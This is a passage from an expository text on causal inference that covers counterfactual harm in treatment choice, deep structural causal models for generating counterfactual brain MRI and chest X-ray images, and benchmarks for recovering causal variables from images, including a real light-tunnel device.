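The two imaginary treatments have the same problem. A trial that found 50% survival without treatment and 80% with it would be compatible with any harm from 0 to 0.2, so we could not use it to tell Treatment 1 from Treatment 2. Monotonicity sets the harm to zero for both, and so does Gumbel-max when there are two outcomes. A hospital that used either assumption to check whether a generally helpful drug had killed anyone would always conclude that it had not.

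Sawant and Stensrud (2025) argue in *Counterfactual Harm* against basing decisions on such comparisons at all. They describe three options for a patient with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active. The numbers in brackets rank the outcomes from worst to best.

| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
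| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2) | 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3) | 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

At least half of patients would have a better outcome with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half would have a better outcome with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. A doctor who starts with no treatment and switches whenever the new option helps at least as many patients as it harms would therefore end up giving weak antibiotics, even though at least two thirds of patients would do better with no treatment.

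Sawant and Stensrud would call a treatment harmful only if it lowers average utility. A trial can measure this, and the resulting ranking cannot put A above B, B above C and C above A. But the ranking depends on the utilities chosen, and Sawant and Stensrud show that any order of the three options is possible with suitable utilities.

Their example undermines a rule that counts how many patients do better or worse, but it is a weaker objection to the definition of Richens and colleagues, which weights each loss by its size. If the default stays fixed at no treatment, each option gets a single penalised score, and ranking the options by these scores cannot produce a circle either. A circle could still arise if doctors changed the default each time they adopted a new standard treatment.

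The two sides also disagree about whether the cause of death should matter when choosing a treatment. Treatments 1 and 2 have the same average utility, and a patient choosing between them faces a 20% risk of death with either. Richens and colleagues reply that doctors would still choose Treatment 1, because they care whether a patient dies from the disease or from the treatment.

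## Brain scans and chest X-rays: generating counterfactual images

The outcome of a counterfactual can also be an image. A neurologist might want to see how a patient's brain scan would have looked if the patient had been ten years younger, to help separate the effects of age from those of disease. A sepsis patient's next state came from a limited list, but a 3D brain scan can have more than three million voxels (the 3D equivalent of pixels).

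The datasets below include labels for a few causes of each image, such as age, sex, brain volume or disease. The image is the final effect in the graph. The analyst assumes the arrows and has to learn the mechanisms.

Ordinary image editors don't use a causal graph, and their results can be odd. In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024) show an editor turning a portrait of a man into one of a woman who still has his beard. If the editor followed a causal graph with an arrow from gender to beard, changing the gender would also remove the beard. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) uses "image counterfactual" for any edit that preserves identity and "causal counterfactual" only for those that follow a causal graph.

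### Neural networks as mechanisms

*Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) defines a deep SCM as an SCM whose mechanisms are neural networks. Abduction is the difficult step because inferring the noise requires running a mechanism backwards, and most neural networks only run forwards.

For single numbers such as brain volume, they use a normalising flow, a chain of invertible functions that reshapes a bell curve into a more complicated distribution. The settings of these functions depend on the variable's direct causes, pa. If x = f(ε; pa), abduction is exact: ε = f⁻¹(x; pa). Training looks for the settings that make the recorded values most probable, using

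p(x | pa) = p(ε) / |∂f/∂ε|.

The division accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes the noise around that point.

Flows are expensive for images because every step has to handle as many numbers as the image has pixels. De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, tried them at high resolution and found the training too unstable. Pawlowski and colleagues instead used a variational autoencoder (VAE), which has two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, z, and the decoder rebuilds the image from z and the image's direct causes. The mechanism is

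x = μ(z, pa) + σ(z, pa) · u,

where the decoder supplies a mean μ and a spread σ for each pixel. The image's noise therefore has two parts. The list z describes broad features such as shape, and u contains whatever detail the decoder missed. The encoder only gives a probability distribution over z, so abduction is approximate. Once the program has drawn a z from that distribution, u follows exactly from (x − μ) / σ.

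Diffusion models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) does abduction by running these steps in reverse, from the image back to noise, and then generates a new image from that noise with different causes. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues warn that noise recovered this way need not be meaningful, so the new image may not preserve the patient's identity.

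*Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) raises a more basic objection. The noise for brain volume can be recovered by inverting a fitted function, but the image noise includes the depth of the slice, the folds of the cortex and the effects of the particular scanner, and nobody has specified a mechanism for any of these. In practice, researchers run the image generator backwards and treat its output as the noise.

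### Making a patient ten years younger

In the brain model of Pawlowski and colleagues, age and sex affect brain volume. Age and brain volume affect the volume of the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities inside the brain. Both volumes affect the image.

Li, Shi and Zhou (2023), in *Causal Image Synthesis of Brain MR in 3D*, consider a 50-year-old woman with a brain volume of 1,000 ml and ask what that volume would be if she were 40. To follow the change through to her scan, suppose that her ventricles measure 29 ml and that the trained networks make the predictions below. The ventricle volume and the predictions are invented.

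| | Brain volume: mean (spread) | Ventricle volume: mean (spread) |
|---|---|---|
| Age 50 | 1,100 ml (100) | 25 ml (8) |
| Age 40 | 1,120 ml (100) | 21 ml (6) |

1. Abduction. Her brain-volume noise is (1,000 − 1,100) / 100 = −1, and her ventricle noise is (29 − 25) / 8 = 0.5. The encoder infers z from the scan, and u follows from z.
2. Intervention. Set her age to 40.
3. Prediction. Her brain volume becomes 1,120 − 1 × 100 = 1,020 ml. The ventricle network receives the new age and the new brain volume, and gives 21 + 0.5 × 6 = 24 ml. The decoder then draws the scan from the new volumes and her own z and u.

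Pawlowski and colleagues fix σ at a constant, which simplifies the last step to

new image = old image + μ(z, new volumes) − μ(z, old volumes).

Suppose a pixel at the edge of a ventricle has a brightness of 70 in the scan. If the decoder predicts 60 with the old volumes and 95 with the new ones, the pixel becomes 70 + 95 − 60 = 105. It gets brighter because the dark ventricle has shrunk away from it. Where the two predictions agree, the pixel doesn't change, so the image keeps the individual folds of the cortex.

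The calculation assumes that a woman whose brain volume is one spread below average at 50 would also be one spread below average at 40. But perhaps her brain volume was average at 40 and a disease has shrunk it since, in which case it would have been 1,120 ml at 40, not 1,020 ml. The neurologist wanted to distinguish these two histories, but that is impossible using a dataset with one scan per person, for the same reason that records could not settle the sepsis counterfactuals.

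### From digits to chest X-rays

Pawlowski and colleagues first tested their method on handwritten digits, altered so that thicker strokes made a digit brighter. Because they had written the true mechanisms, they could compute the correct counterfactual images. They compared how accurately three models generated counterfactual images with thicker strokes. Errors are average differences in pixel brightness, which ranges from 0 to 255.

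| Model | Error in the counterfactual | Error in rebuilding the original |
|---|---|---|
| Image ignores thickness and brightness | 41.6 | 4.50 |
| Image uses both, but thickness does not affect brightness | 31.8 | 4.26 |
| Correct graph | 17.6 | 4.43 |

Leaving out one arrow increased the counterfactual error by about 80%. But the model without that arrow was slightly better at rebuilding the original images, so anyone choosing a model by that measure would have picked the one with the larger counterfactual error.

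The team then trained on 13,750 brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study, using one 64 × 64 pixel slice per person. In the counterfactual images, raising a person's age shrank the brain and slightly enlarged the ventricles, as expected. The team could only judge these images by eye because they had no true counterfactuals to compare them against.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues reached a resolution of 192 × 192 pixels with a hierarchical VAE (HVAE), which spreads z over many layers, from coarse shape to fine texture. They used about 26,000 brain images and added the type of MRI scan as a variable and an arrow from sex to the image. They also modelled chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR hospital database, with age, sex, race and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) as causes of the image, and age also affecting the chance of effusion. Effusion is a yes-or-no variable, so its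 mechanism uses Gumbel-max and relies on that method's assumptions.

The researchers found that intervening on brain volume can have little effect on the generated image. The list z may already contain the patient's brain volume, in which case the decoder can rebuild every training image without using the volume supplied to it.

Their remedy is counterfactual training. The program randomly intervenes on a variable and generates the resulting image, and a separate predictor network estimates the variable's value from that image. The program then adjusts the image mechanism to bring the estimate closer to the intended value, under the constraint that the model's fit to real images does not get worse.

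| Variable changed | Before | After | Same predictor on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume (error, ml) | 64.1 | 25.5 | 26.8 |
| Ventricle volume (error, ml) | 3.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Age, from X-ray (error, years) | 10.1 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Race, from X-ray (AUC) | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Pleural effusion (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

AUC measures how well the predictor separates two groups, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The improvements are large, but they were measured with the same predictors that guided the training. After training, these predictors recognised race and effusion more easily in the generated X-rays than in real ones. Mild cases and wrong labels among the real X-rays may explain part of this difference, but the generator may also have learned to exaggerate whatever cues the predictors rely on.

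*Positional Segmentor-Guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Spatially Localized Image Synthesis* (2026) cites evidence that such predictors use spurious cues, including some from the wrong part of the image. The paper replaces these predictors with networks that outline anatomical regions, so the training signal comes from measurements of the region itself.

### Tests without a true counterfactual

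In *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023), Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues derive three tests from properties that counterfactuals have in every causal model. One of the three, reversibility, also requires the mechanism to be invertible. Melistas and colleagues add a test of minimality and a check that the images look realistic.

- Composition: changing nothing should return the original image. Testers often repeat this ten times to let small errors build up.
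- Reversibility: changing a cause and then changing it back should also return the original.
- Effectiveness: if the intervention sets the ventricles to 24 ml, the new image should show ventricles of 24 ml.
- Minimality: the image should not change more than the intervention requires.

A model that fails badly on composition or effectiveness is flawed, but passing is weaker evidence that a model is sound. For example, a program that always returns the original image scores perfectly on composition and reversibility, and fails only on effectiveness. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) proposes a stricter version of composition, which checks whether making several changes one at a time gives the same image as making them all together.

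Effectiveness is the hardest to measure because it requires reading the variable's value off the generated image. Monteiro and colleagues warn that a predictor trained to do this may rely on correlated features instead. If older people in the data usually have larger ventricles, for example, an age predictor may mostly be measuring ventricle size.

Even a model with perfect scores on the first three tests can be wrong. The two models described earlier fit the same data but predict different treated outcomes, 0.7 and 0.3, for an untreated patient at −0.3. Both return the original outcome when nothing changes and can undo a change, and in both the sign of the outcome shows whether the patient was treated. Minimality would favour 0.3 because it is closer to the original, while the rule that patients keep their rank favours 0.7. The three properties hold in every causal model, so satisfying them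 shows only that the answers are consistent with some SCM, which may not be the one that produced the data.

Realism is even weaker evidence. Li and colleagues asked a clinician with over 30 years' experience to tell real scans from synthetic ones in a set of 50, and the clinician was right half the time. Synthetic scans that look this real may still be wrong for the patient.

A more direct test would use people who had two scans. Pawlowski and colleagues suggest treating a scan taken a few years later as an approximate counterfactual for age. Li and colleagues had repeat scans but used them only as a reference for their similarity score, where 1 means identical. Two scans of one person more than a year apart scored 0.85 on average, and scans of two different people scored 0.71. A counterfactual that made the brain 5% smaller scored 0.92 against the original, and one that made it 15% smaller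 scored 0.78. These scores suggest that small edits preserve a person's anatomy, but they don't test whether the model predicts how that person would age.

### Six generators for 3D scans

*Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared six generators on 4,578 scans from ADNI, a study of Alzheimer's disease. Three were autoencoders. The other three were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train one network to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. GANs need an added encoder for abduction. The causes were the volumes of the ventricles and of six regions of the cortex. A segmentation program, SynthSeg, measured these volumes in the generated scans.

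The table shows how far images drifted in the composition and reversibility tests, and the error in ventricle volume when the ventricles were the target. The last column shows the ventricle error on NCANDA, a study of people aged 12 to 28, without retraining. Lower values are better in every column.

| Generator | Composition, 10 passes | Reversibility, 3 cycles | Ventricle error, ADNI | Ventricle error, NCANDA |
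|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.143 | 0.141 | 0.028 | 0.488 |
| HVAE | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| VAE-GLM | 0.097 | 0.069 | 0.104 | 0.096 |
| GAN | 0.409 | 0.363 | 0.189 | 0.140 |
| GAN, fine-tuned | 0.596 | 0.542 | 0.198 | 0.116 |
| HA-GAN | 0.175 | 0.176 | 0.112 | 0.443 |

The plain VAE changed the ventricles most accurately in ADNI, but its scans were blurry and its error rose about seventeenfold on the younger group. The HVAE and the VAE-GLM, which uses a linear model to connect the volumes to the compressed image, performed best overall.

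All six did poorly on minimality. For four of the cortical regions, the volume ended up further from its intended value when a model was supposed to leave the region unchanged than when it was supposed to change it. Sun and colleagues call for new architectures, but they also suspect that current causal models miss how brain structures depend on one another. Their graph has no arrows between regions, so it implies that one lobe can grow without affecting its neighbours, even though a larger lobe leaves less room for them inside the skull. Some of the apparent failures may therefore occur because the generators have learned anatomical dependencies that the graph omits.

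In *Latent Causal Modeling for 3D Brain MRI Counterfactuals*, Peng, Xia and colleagues (2024) avoid learning the causal mechanism in voxel space. They first compress each scan into a grid of numerical features, then fit a linear regression that predicts the features from their causes. Abduction only requires subtracting the predicted features from the actual ones, which gives the noise. Adding that noise to the prediction for the new causes gives the counterfactual features, which a decoder turns back into a scan. In 400 generated scans, half of the 24 brain structures measured differed from those in real scans by less than 0.2 standard deviations on average. This compares groups, so it doesn't test whether any individual counterfactual is right.

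### What the graph leaves out

Each of these models relies on a causal graph that its designers assumed, and an image can look convincing even when an arrow in the graph is wrong. To show how an Alzheimer's patient's brain would look without the disease, Li and colleagues set the patient's score on a cognitive test to its maximum of 30, and the model generated an image with smaller ventricles and more grey matter. Their graph makes the test score a cause of the ventricle and grey matter volumes. In fact, losing brain tissue lowers the score, and coaching a patient to do better on the test would not restore any tissue. The score may be a reasonable stand-in for the severity of the disease, but the model's prediction of what changing the score would do is wrong.

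Missing variables cause similar trouble. Suppose a hospital uses portable X-ray machines for its sickest patients. The chest X-ray graph has no variable for the machine, so a model could learn that pleural effusion makes an image look like a portable X-ray. Setting effusion to "yes" would then add both the fluid and the look of the portable machine. Pawlowski and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes there are no hidden confounders and needs every variable to be recorded for every patient. Recorded variables can also cause problems. Software measured the brain volumes in their data from the scans, so the supposed cause of each image is an estimate made from that image.

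The HVAE also failed when Melistas and colleagues tried it on larger images, faces at 256 × 256 pixels, possibly because the predictors used in counterfactual training can no longer guide so many pixels. Some newer work, including *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026), starts from large pretrained image models instead.

Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, classify deep SCMs as intrinsically interpretable, meaning understandable by design. This is true of the graph and largely true of the scalar variables. A doctor can see that the model changed a brain volume from 1,000 to 1,020 ml and can dispute it. But the step from volumes to pixels uses a network with millions of parameters (about 17 million in the HVAE for brain scans), and no one can tell from them why a particular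 fold moved. The linear version by Peng and colleagues has simple coefficients, but they act on compressed features that have no names.

*Integrating Anatomical Priors into a Causal Diffusion Model* (2025) makes more of the process visible. Its deep SCM updates the volume of each brain region, the program redraws the outlines to match, and a diffusion model then fills in the scan. A radiologist can check the outlines before looking at the finished image. If a ventricle has the wrong shape in the outlines, the error arose before the diffusion model ran.

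## A light tunnel with a camera: recovering causal variables from pixels

The brain-scan and X-ray models started with labels for some of the causes of each image. A camera on its own supplies only pixels, so researchers have to work out which variables the pixels depend on before they can draw a causal graph of the scene.

Pixels make poor causal variables. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, which rise and fall together because the same lamp lights them all, not because they affect one another. Setting one pixel to black changes the file but not the lamp. If the camera turns slightly, the same pixel shows a different object.

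Kori and Russo use the example of a robot looking at a red block and a blue block on a table. Their causal graph connects properties such as the blocks' positions, speeds and points of contact rather than pixels, so the robot must first infer these properties from the image. Causal representation learning is the attempt to recover variables like these, and often the arrows between them, from raw data. It is harder than the gene problem, where sequencing measured every variable and only the arrows were unknown.

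### Why images alone are not enough

von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, divide the problem into parts. There is an SCM whose variables V are latent, meaning that nobody measures them directly. A mixing function f turns their values into an image, X = f(V). The learner sees only X, and has to find the causal graph and a way to run f backwards. They assume that f is smooth, that two different settings of V never produce the same image, and that the learner knows how many latent variables there are.

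Even with these assumptions, any number of images can leave the variables undetermined. Suppose a red lamp and a green lamp light a scene. Their brightnesses R and G vary independently, and we measure each on a scale where it has a standard normal distribution. Now define

A = (R + G) / √2

B = (R − G) / √2

A is the overall brightness, and B is how far the light leans towards red. Both have variance (1 + 1) / 2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1) / 2 = 0, so A and B are also independent standard normal variables. We can recover the lamp values as R = (A + B) / √2 and G = (A − B) / √2. A second model could therefore treat A and B as the latent variables and use a mixing function that first computes R and G and then produces the image. Both models give every image the same probability, so no algorithm could choose between them from the images alone. The change from R and G to A and B is a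 rotation by 45 degrees, and any other angle would work too.

The models differ when someone adjusts a lamp. Turning up the red lamp is an intervention on one variable in the first model, but it changes both variables in the second.

Rotations preserve the distribution only in special cases such as this one, but the ambiguity is general. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) notes that the mixing function can undo any one-to-one relabelling of the latent variables, so the model is never identifiable without further restrictions. Relabelling can even remove the arrows. The noise terms determine V, so an image that depends on V is also a function of the noise. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that a model with the noise terms as its variables and no arrows fits the images equally well. In the school example, this would mean replacing the homework variable with "homework beyond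 what encouragement explains".

### Interventions, views and sequences

Experiments that each change one variable can rule out many of these alternatives. Suppose an experiment raises the average of R by 1. In the lamp model, only R changes. In the other model, the averages of A and B both rise by 0.71, and because A and B were independent, there is no arrow between them to explain why both changed. An analyst who knows that the experiment changed only one mechanism can therefore reject the model with A and B.

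Some incorrect pairs of variables also pass this test. One example is R and the sum S = R + G, with an arrow R → S. Raising R raises S through the arrow, and raising G raises only S, so each experiment still looks like an intervention on one variable. To rule out this pair, we must know that the interventions are perfect, meaning that they cut the target off from its usual causes. A perfect intervention on S would leave it unrelated to R, but the two remain correlated in the data. For the same reason, von Kügelgen and colleagues assume perfect interventions.

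Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, build on a way to turn such experiments into an algorithm. Take two sets of images, each made while a perfect intervention drew the red lamp's brightness from a different distribution, q₁ or q₂. All the other mechanisms are the same in both sets, so they cancel when we divide the probability density of an image x in one set by its density in the other:

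p₁(x) / p₂(x) = q₁(r) / q₂(r).

A classifier trained to tell the two sets apart estimates this ratio. If R has mean 1 in the first set and mean 0 in the second, with variance 1 in both, the logarithm of the ratio is r − 0.5. The classifier therefore recovers the lamp's brightness from pixels, apart from a constant, without any brightness labels. Comparing images from an intervention with undisturbed images is more complicated, because the lamp's usual mechanism may depend on other variables, which then enter the ratio too.

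This helps explain why the most general guarantee requires two interventions per variable. Von Kügelgen and colleagues place no restriction on the shape of the mechanisms. For two latent variables, they prove that an undisturbed dataset and one perfect intervention on each variable are enough, unless the distributions are finely tuned to each other. For more than two, their proof assumes two different perfect interventions on each variable. The learner need not know which variable each experiment targeted. A method by Simon Buchholz and colleagues needs only one intervention per variable, but it assumes a linear latent SCM with normally distributed noise.

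A learner can also use several views of the same situation, such as a camera and a light meter. In 2024 Dingling Yao and colleagues proved that a learner can recover whatever variables two views share, provided each view is a smooth, invertible function of the variables behind it. The result places few restrictions on how the variables are distributed, but the learner recovers the shared variables only as a block, without separating them from one another. If two views share both lamps, the learner may return A and B instead of R and G.

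Image sequences can also help recover causal variables. CITRIS, a method from 2022, learns from sequences in which someone keeps intervening, along with a record of which variable they changed at each step. It assumes that each variable depends only on the previous step, that the rules stay the same over time, and that variables don't affect each other within a step.

These theorems describe what a learner could recover from unlimited data, a limitation that *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) acknowledges in its own results and in much of the field's work. They don't show how well the methods work with a limited number of images. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) describes even the basic statistical behaviour of such estimators as poorly understood, and gives finite-sample guarantees only for the linear case.

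### Up to permutation and rescaling

Under the strongest of these guarantees, the learner recovers each variable "up to permutation and rescaling". Permutation means the order is arbitrary, so the red lamp might be the learner's third variable in one run and its first in another. Rescaling allows any smooth, one-to-one change of units, including nonlinear changes and ones that reverse the scale.

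Someone still has to name and calibrate the recovered variables, for instance by turning up the red lamp and seeing which one changes. Until then, nobody can use the model to predict what would happen under do(R = 200), and its graph shows only arrows between numbered boxes.

Whether the missing units matter depends on the question, as Yao, Huang and colleagues explain in *The third pillar of causal analysis?* (2025). We don't need units to adjust for a confounder, because the back-door formula for the kidney stones sums over stone sizes, and the sum is the same if we call the sizes "small" and "large" or "7" and "−2". But we do need them to estimate an average effect on a latent outcome. Suppose a treatment changes everyone's outcome from 4 to either 1 or 8, with equal probability. The average rises from 4 to 4.5. If the learner recovered the base-2 logarithm of the outcome instead, the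 average would fall from 2 to 1.5, and the treatment would look harmful.

Kori and Russo extend this reasoning to a whole world model by specifying, for each component, which differences between two models are harmless. For example, one model may store the red block in slot 1 and the blue block in slot 2, while a second model does the reverse. The swap is harmless if the part of the second model that handles actions also swaps the slots. Otherwise, a robot told to push the red block will push the blue one.

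The differences that count as harmless vary between components. Some theorems allow a latent state to be stretched, shifted and mixed by any invertible linear map. For a graph learned from observations alone, the standard is Markov equivalence, which does not determine the effects of actions. Kori and Russo conclude that guarantees for the separate parts combine into a guarantee about the robot's plans only when all the parts use the same relabelling and the robot's goals rank the relabelled states in the same way. Their paper offers this as a framework and leaves algorithms and experiments to later work.

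### Five inputs and a camera

Researchers usually test these methods on data they generate to fit their own assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used a real device instead. It is a long box with a coloured light source at one end, two polarizing filters on rotating frames, and a camera that photographs the light. A computer controls five inputs: the brightness of the red, green and blue LEDs (R, G and B, each from 0 to 255) and the angles of the two filters (θ₁ and θ₂). Sensors also record the light at three positions, the current the source draws and the filter angles.

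The physics is simple. *The Causal Chambers* (2024), which introduced the device, gives an idealised formula for the colour the camera records:

colour = cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) · (R, G, B) / 255.

When the filters are 60 degrees apart, a quarter of the light gets through, so a red setting of 200 appears at about 20% of the maximum. Real filters let some light through even when they are at right angles, and they distort the colour slightly near that angle.

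Turning both filters by the same amount leaves cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) unchanged, so the two angles cannot be determined separately from the colour alone. Reflections from the frames make this possible because they form a ring around the edge of the image. Different inputs therefore give different images, as the theorems require. Many of the theorems also assume there is no noise, but the device has some. The LEDs flicker 2,000 times a second and the camera adds its own errors. The filters change the size of both effects, so the noise is not simply added to a clean image.

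Gamella and colleagues chose one method of each kind, partly based on which had code available. For comparison, they also ran every method on a noiseless simulator of the tunnel, in which a small neural network computes each image from the five inputs.

For Buchholz's interventional method, the computer drew the inputs from a linear SCM with normal noise, as the method assumes. The dataset had 10,000 images without interventions and 10,000 for each of five interventions, each of which shifted the mean of one input. The mean correlation coefficient is the average absolute correlation between learned and true variables, paired to make that average as high as possible. Graph errors are missing or extra arrows, so a reversed arrow counts as two. The CITRIS scores are R² values, where R² is the share of the variation in a true input that the learned variables can predict.

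| Method and score | Real images | Simulated images | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional: mean correlation with the true inputs | 0.285 | 0.891 | 1 |
| Interventional: graph errors | 7.6 | 2.0 | 0 |
| CITRIS: R² for the matching input | 0.092 | 0.120 | 1 |
| CITRIS: highest R² for a different input | 0.620 | 0.636 | 0 |

The interventional method did well on simulated images. On real ones it failed to recover the variables, and five runs from different random starting points gave very different graphs. The researchers also helped the method by keeping exactly as many arrows as the true graph has, a number no real user would know. The average number of graph errors never fell below 6 in any of the 54 combinations of training settings they tried.

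Gamella and colleagues blame the noise, because the method's code assumes that the inputs determine the image exactly. Their explanation is plausible, but the simulator also smooths out some fine detail in the ring of reflections. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would test the explanation more directly.

The researchers trained CITRIS on 80,000 images from a sequence in which the inputs depended on one another. Green followed red, blue followed green, and the second filter turned towards the first or away from it depending on whether blue was brighter than red. The method failed about equally on real and simulated images, so noise cannot be the main reason, but the researchers could not work out what was. They had left out a step for choosing the best version of the model, because it requires the true values of the inputs, but they found no sign in the scores they calculated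 during training that this mattered.

The multi-view method partly succeeded. When the views were the camera and a group of light and current sensors, it recovered the three shared colours fairly well, with R² of roughly 0.8 for red, 0.7 for green and 0.9 for blue in most settings tried. It did so even though different colour settings can give similar sensor readings, which breaks one of the theorem's assumptions.

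Pairing the camera with an angle sensor should have been easier, because the sensor's reading is almost exactly the angle, but R² for the shared angle ranged from about 0.1 to 0.5. The part of the model that processed the sensor reading learned the angle, but the part that processed the image did not. Results on simulated images were similar.

The images nevertheless contained enough information to recover all five inputs, including the angles. When Gamella and colleagues trained the same image network with the true angles as labels, it recovered them with an R² of 0.993. A small network trained on 5,000 labelled images recovered all five inputs with an R² of 0.976 on the images made for the first two methods and 0.914 on the CITRIS images. These networks were given the true values during training, so it would be unfair to expect the unlabelled methods to match them.

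Gamella and colleagues originally wrote in their abstract that the methods "all fail to recover" the causal factors. After discussions with Francesco Locatello, a co-author of the multi-view method, they corrected the paper to say that the methods do not consistently recover them.

### What the tunnel cannot test

The causal arrows between the inputs existed only in a computer program, which the researchers wrote to suit each method. Nothing in the tunnel makes green light depend on red light. The experiment therefore tests assumptions about how causes produce images, but it cannot show whether the causes of real images follow a linear SCM or change one mechanism at a time.

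It also had an agreed list of true variables because the device has five controls, whereas someone filming a street has no such list. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the related point that identifiability concerns what can be recovered from data and does not determine which entities exist.

As Gamella and colleagues stress, failure on the light tunnel is more informative than success. A method that fails there will probably struggle with harder scenes, but one that succeeds might still fail elsewhere. They tested only one method of each kind, though, so the results are weaker evidence about the field.

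### Blocks and single variables

*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested more methods on more complicated scenes, all of them simulated. Its benchmark has about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos of people in rooms, physics experiments, robots and traffic, and includes the true value of every latent variable.

They report two scores. The mean correlation coefficient measures how closely each learned variable matches one true variable, and R² for a block measures how well the learned variables together predict the true ones. In the two-lamp example, overall brightness A and colour balance B together predict R and G perfectly, so R² is 1, but each correlates with either lamp at only 0.71. If a learner mixed four independent variables evenly, R² would still be 1, but the mean correlation would be 0.5.

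The table gives averages over three image scenes: a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and the refraction of light.

| Method | Mean correlation, single variables | R², block |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive Learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Three of the four methods trained without labels captured most of the information but left the variables mixed together. Video was harder, and the best of five methods reached mean correlations of only about 0.25 on a scene of falling objects and one of a robot, with R² of 0.59 and 0.65.

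A block of mixed variables is enough for some purposes. Yao, Huang and colleagues point out that an analyst can adjust for a set of confounders even if the learner has mixed them together, as long as no other variables are mixed in. But someone choosing an action needs to know what turning up the red lamp alone would do, and they can't work that out from a block that mixes brightness and colour balance.

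The correlations are low partly because the methods were used outside the conditions they were designed for. Multiview and Contrastive Learning are guaranteed to recover only blocks of variables. Sufficient Change needs at least 2n + 1 different settings, where n is the number of variables that differ between them, and the scenes had four. When Chen and colleagues generated a new version of the spring scene with enough settings, the method's mean correlation clearly improved. In another test, giving it wrong labels for the settings lowered R² to −6.8, far worse than guessing the average every time.

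That sensitivity is a concern for anyone planning to use such a method outside a simulator, because a user can count the settings in a dataset but cannot directly check how many latent variables differ between them.

### Later attempts

Researchers have kept using the light tunnel, but mostly for easier problems. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (2026) uses it to learn a graph over ten measured quantities without information about which colour each intervention changed. *CIDER-FM* (2026) predicts how the red setting affects one light sensor when the filter angles are hidden. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) uses the tunnel's images, but trains with labels on features from an existing vision model. Since the original test, no method seems to have recovered the five inputs from the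 real images without labels.

The most encouraging recent result comes from simulated images of a robot arm. Acartürk and colleagues generated pairs of perfect interventions on each of six joints and used the density ratios described above to learn the joint angles without labels. Their errors were smaller on all six joints than those of RoboPEPP, a network that estimates a robot's pose, when RoboPEPP had labels for 1% of the images. With labels for 5%, or about 6,500 poses, RoboPEPP did about as well or better on every joint. The label-free method's typical error was around 7 degrees for the best joint and 27 degrees for the worst. With all the labels, RoboPEPP's worst joint was off by about 6 degrees.

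They also proved a theorem for experiments that can change several variables at once without cutting them off from their causes. It guarantees recovery of all the affected variables as one block, provided that the block contains all the direct causes of its members and that the experiments differ enough from one another.

They then tested a case the theorem doesn't cover, using videos in which moving one joint also disturbed the others. The learner described each frame with 32 numbers, some of them reserved for the joints. The reserved numbers predicted 61% of the variation in the joint angles, compared with 23% when the researchers left out the part of the training that enforces the block.

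This is progress on untidy interventions. But the images were clean computer renderings, so the result doesn't address the camera noise that Gamella and colleagues blame for the interventional method's failure.

### What the theorems are for

Defenders of the field would say that low benchmark scores do not refute a theorem. The proofs show which combinations of data and assumptions could be enough to recover the causal variables. With that knowledge, an experimenter can avoid collecting a million more images of the two lamps when a few thousand with one lamp altered would be more useful. Gamella and colleagues do not dispute the mathematics, but they argue that the theory is already quite advanced and that the field now needs reliable, well-tested software. They found that small choices in preparing the data could decide whether a method worked.

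Yao, Huang and colleagues also argue that the usual scores are misleading when the latent variables affect one another. Suppose Z₂ = 2Z₁ + e, where Z₁ and e both have variance 1, and a learner recovers Z₁ perfectly but ignores Z₂. The learned variable will still predict 4/5 of the variation in Z₂, because Z₁ does, so a perfect learner should get an R² of 0.8 for the wrong variable.

*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* proposes treating each learned variable as a measuring instrument and checking what it responds to. Its score, T-MEX, is based on testing whether a learned variable still depends on each true variable when the others are held fixed, and it counts the results that differ from what the theorem predicts. In a test with a simulated confounder, a well-trained model had an R² of 0.998 for the confounder and an average of 0.12 mismatches. A deliberately contaminated copy still had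 an R² of 0.94, but it had 2 mismatches out of a possible 3, and adjusting for it gave a biased estimate of the treatment effect.

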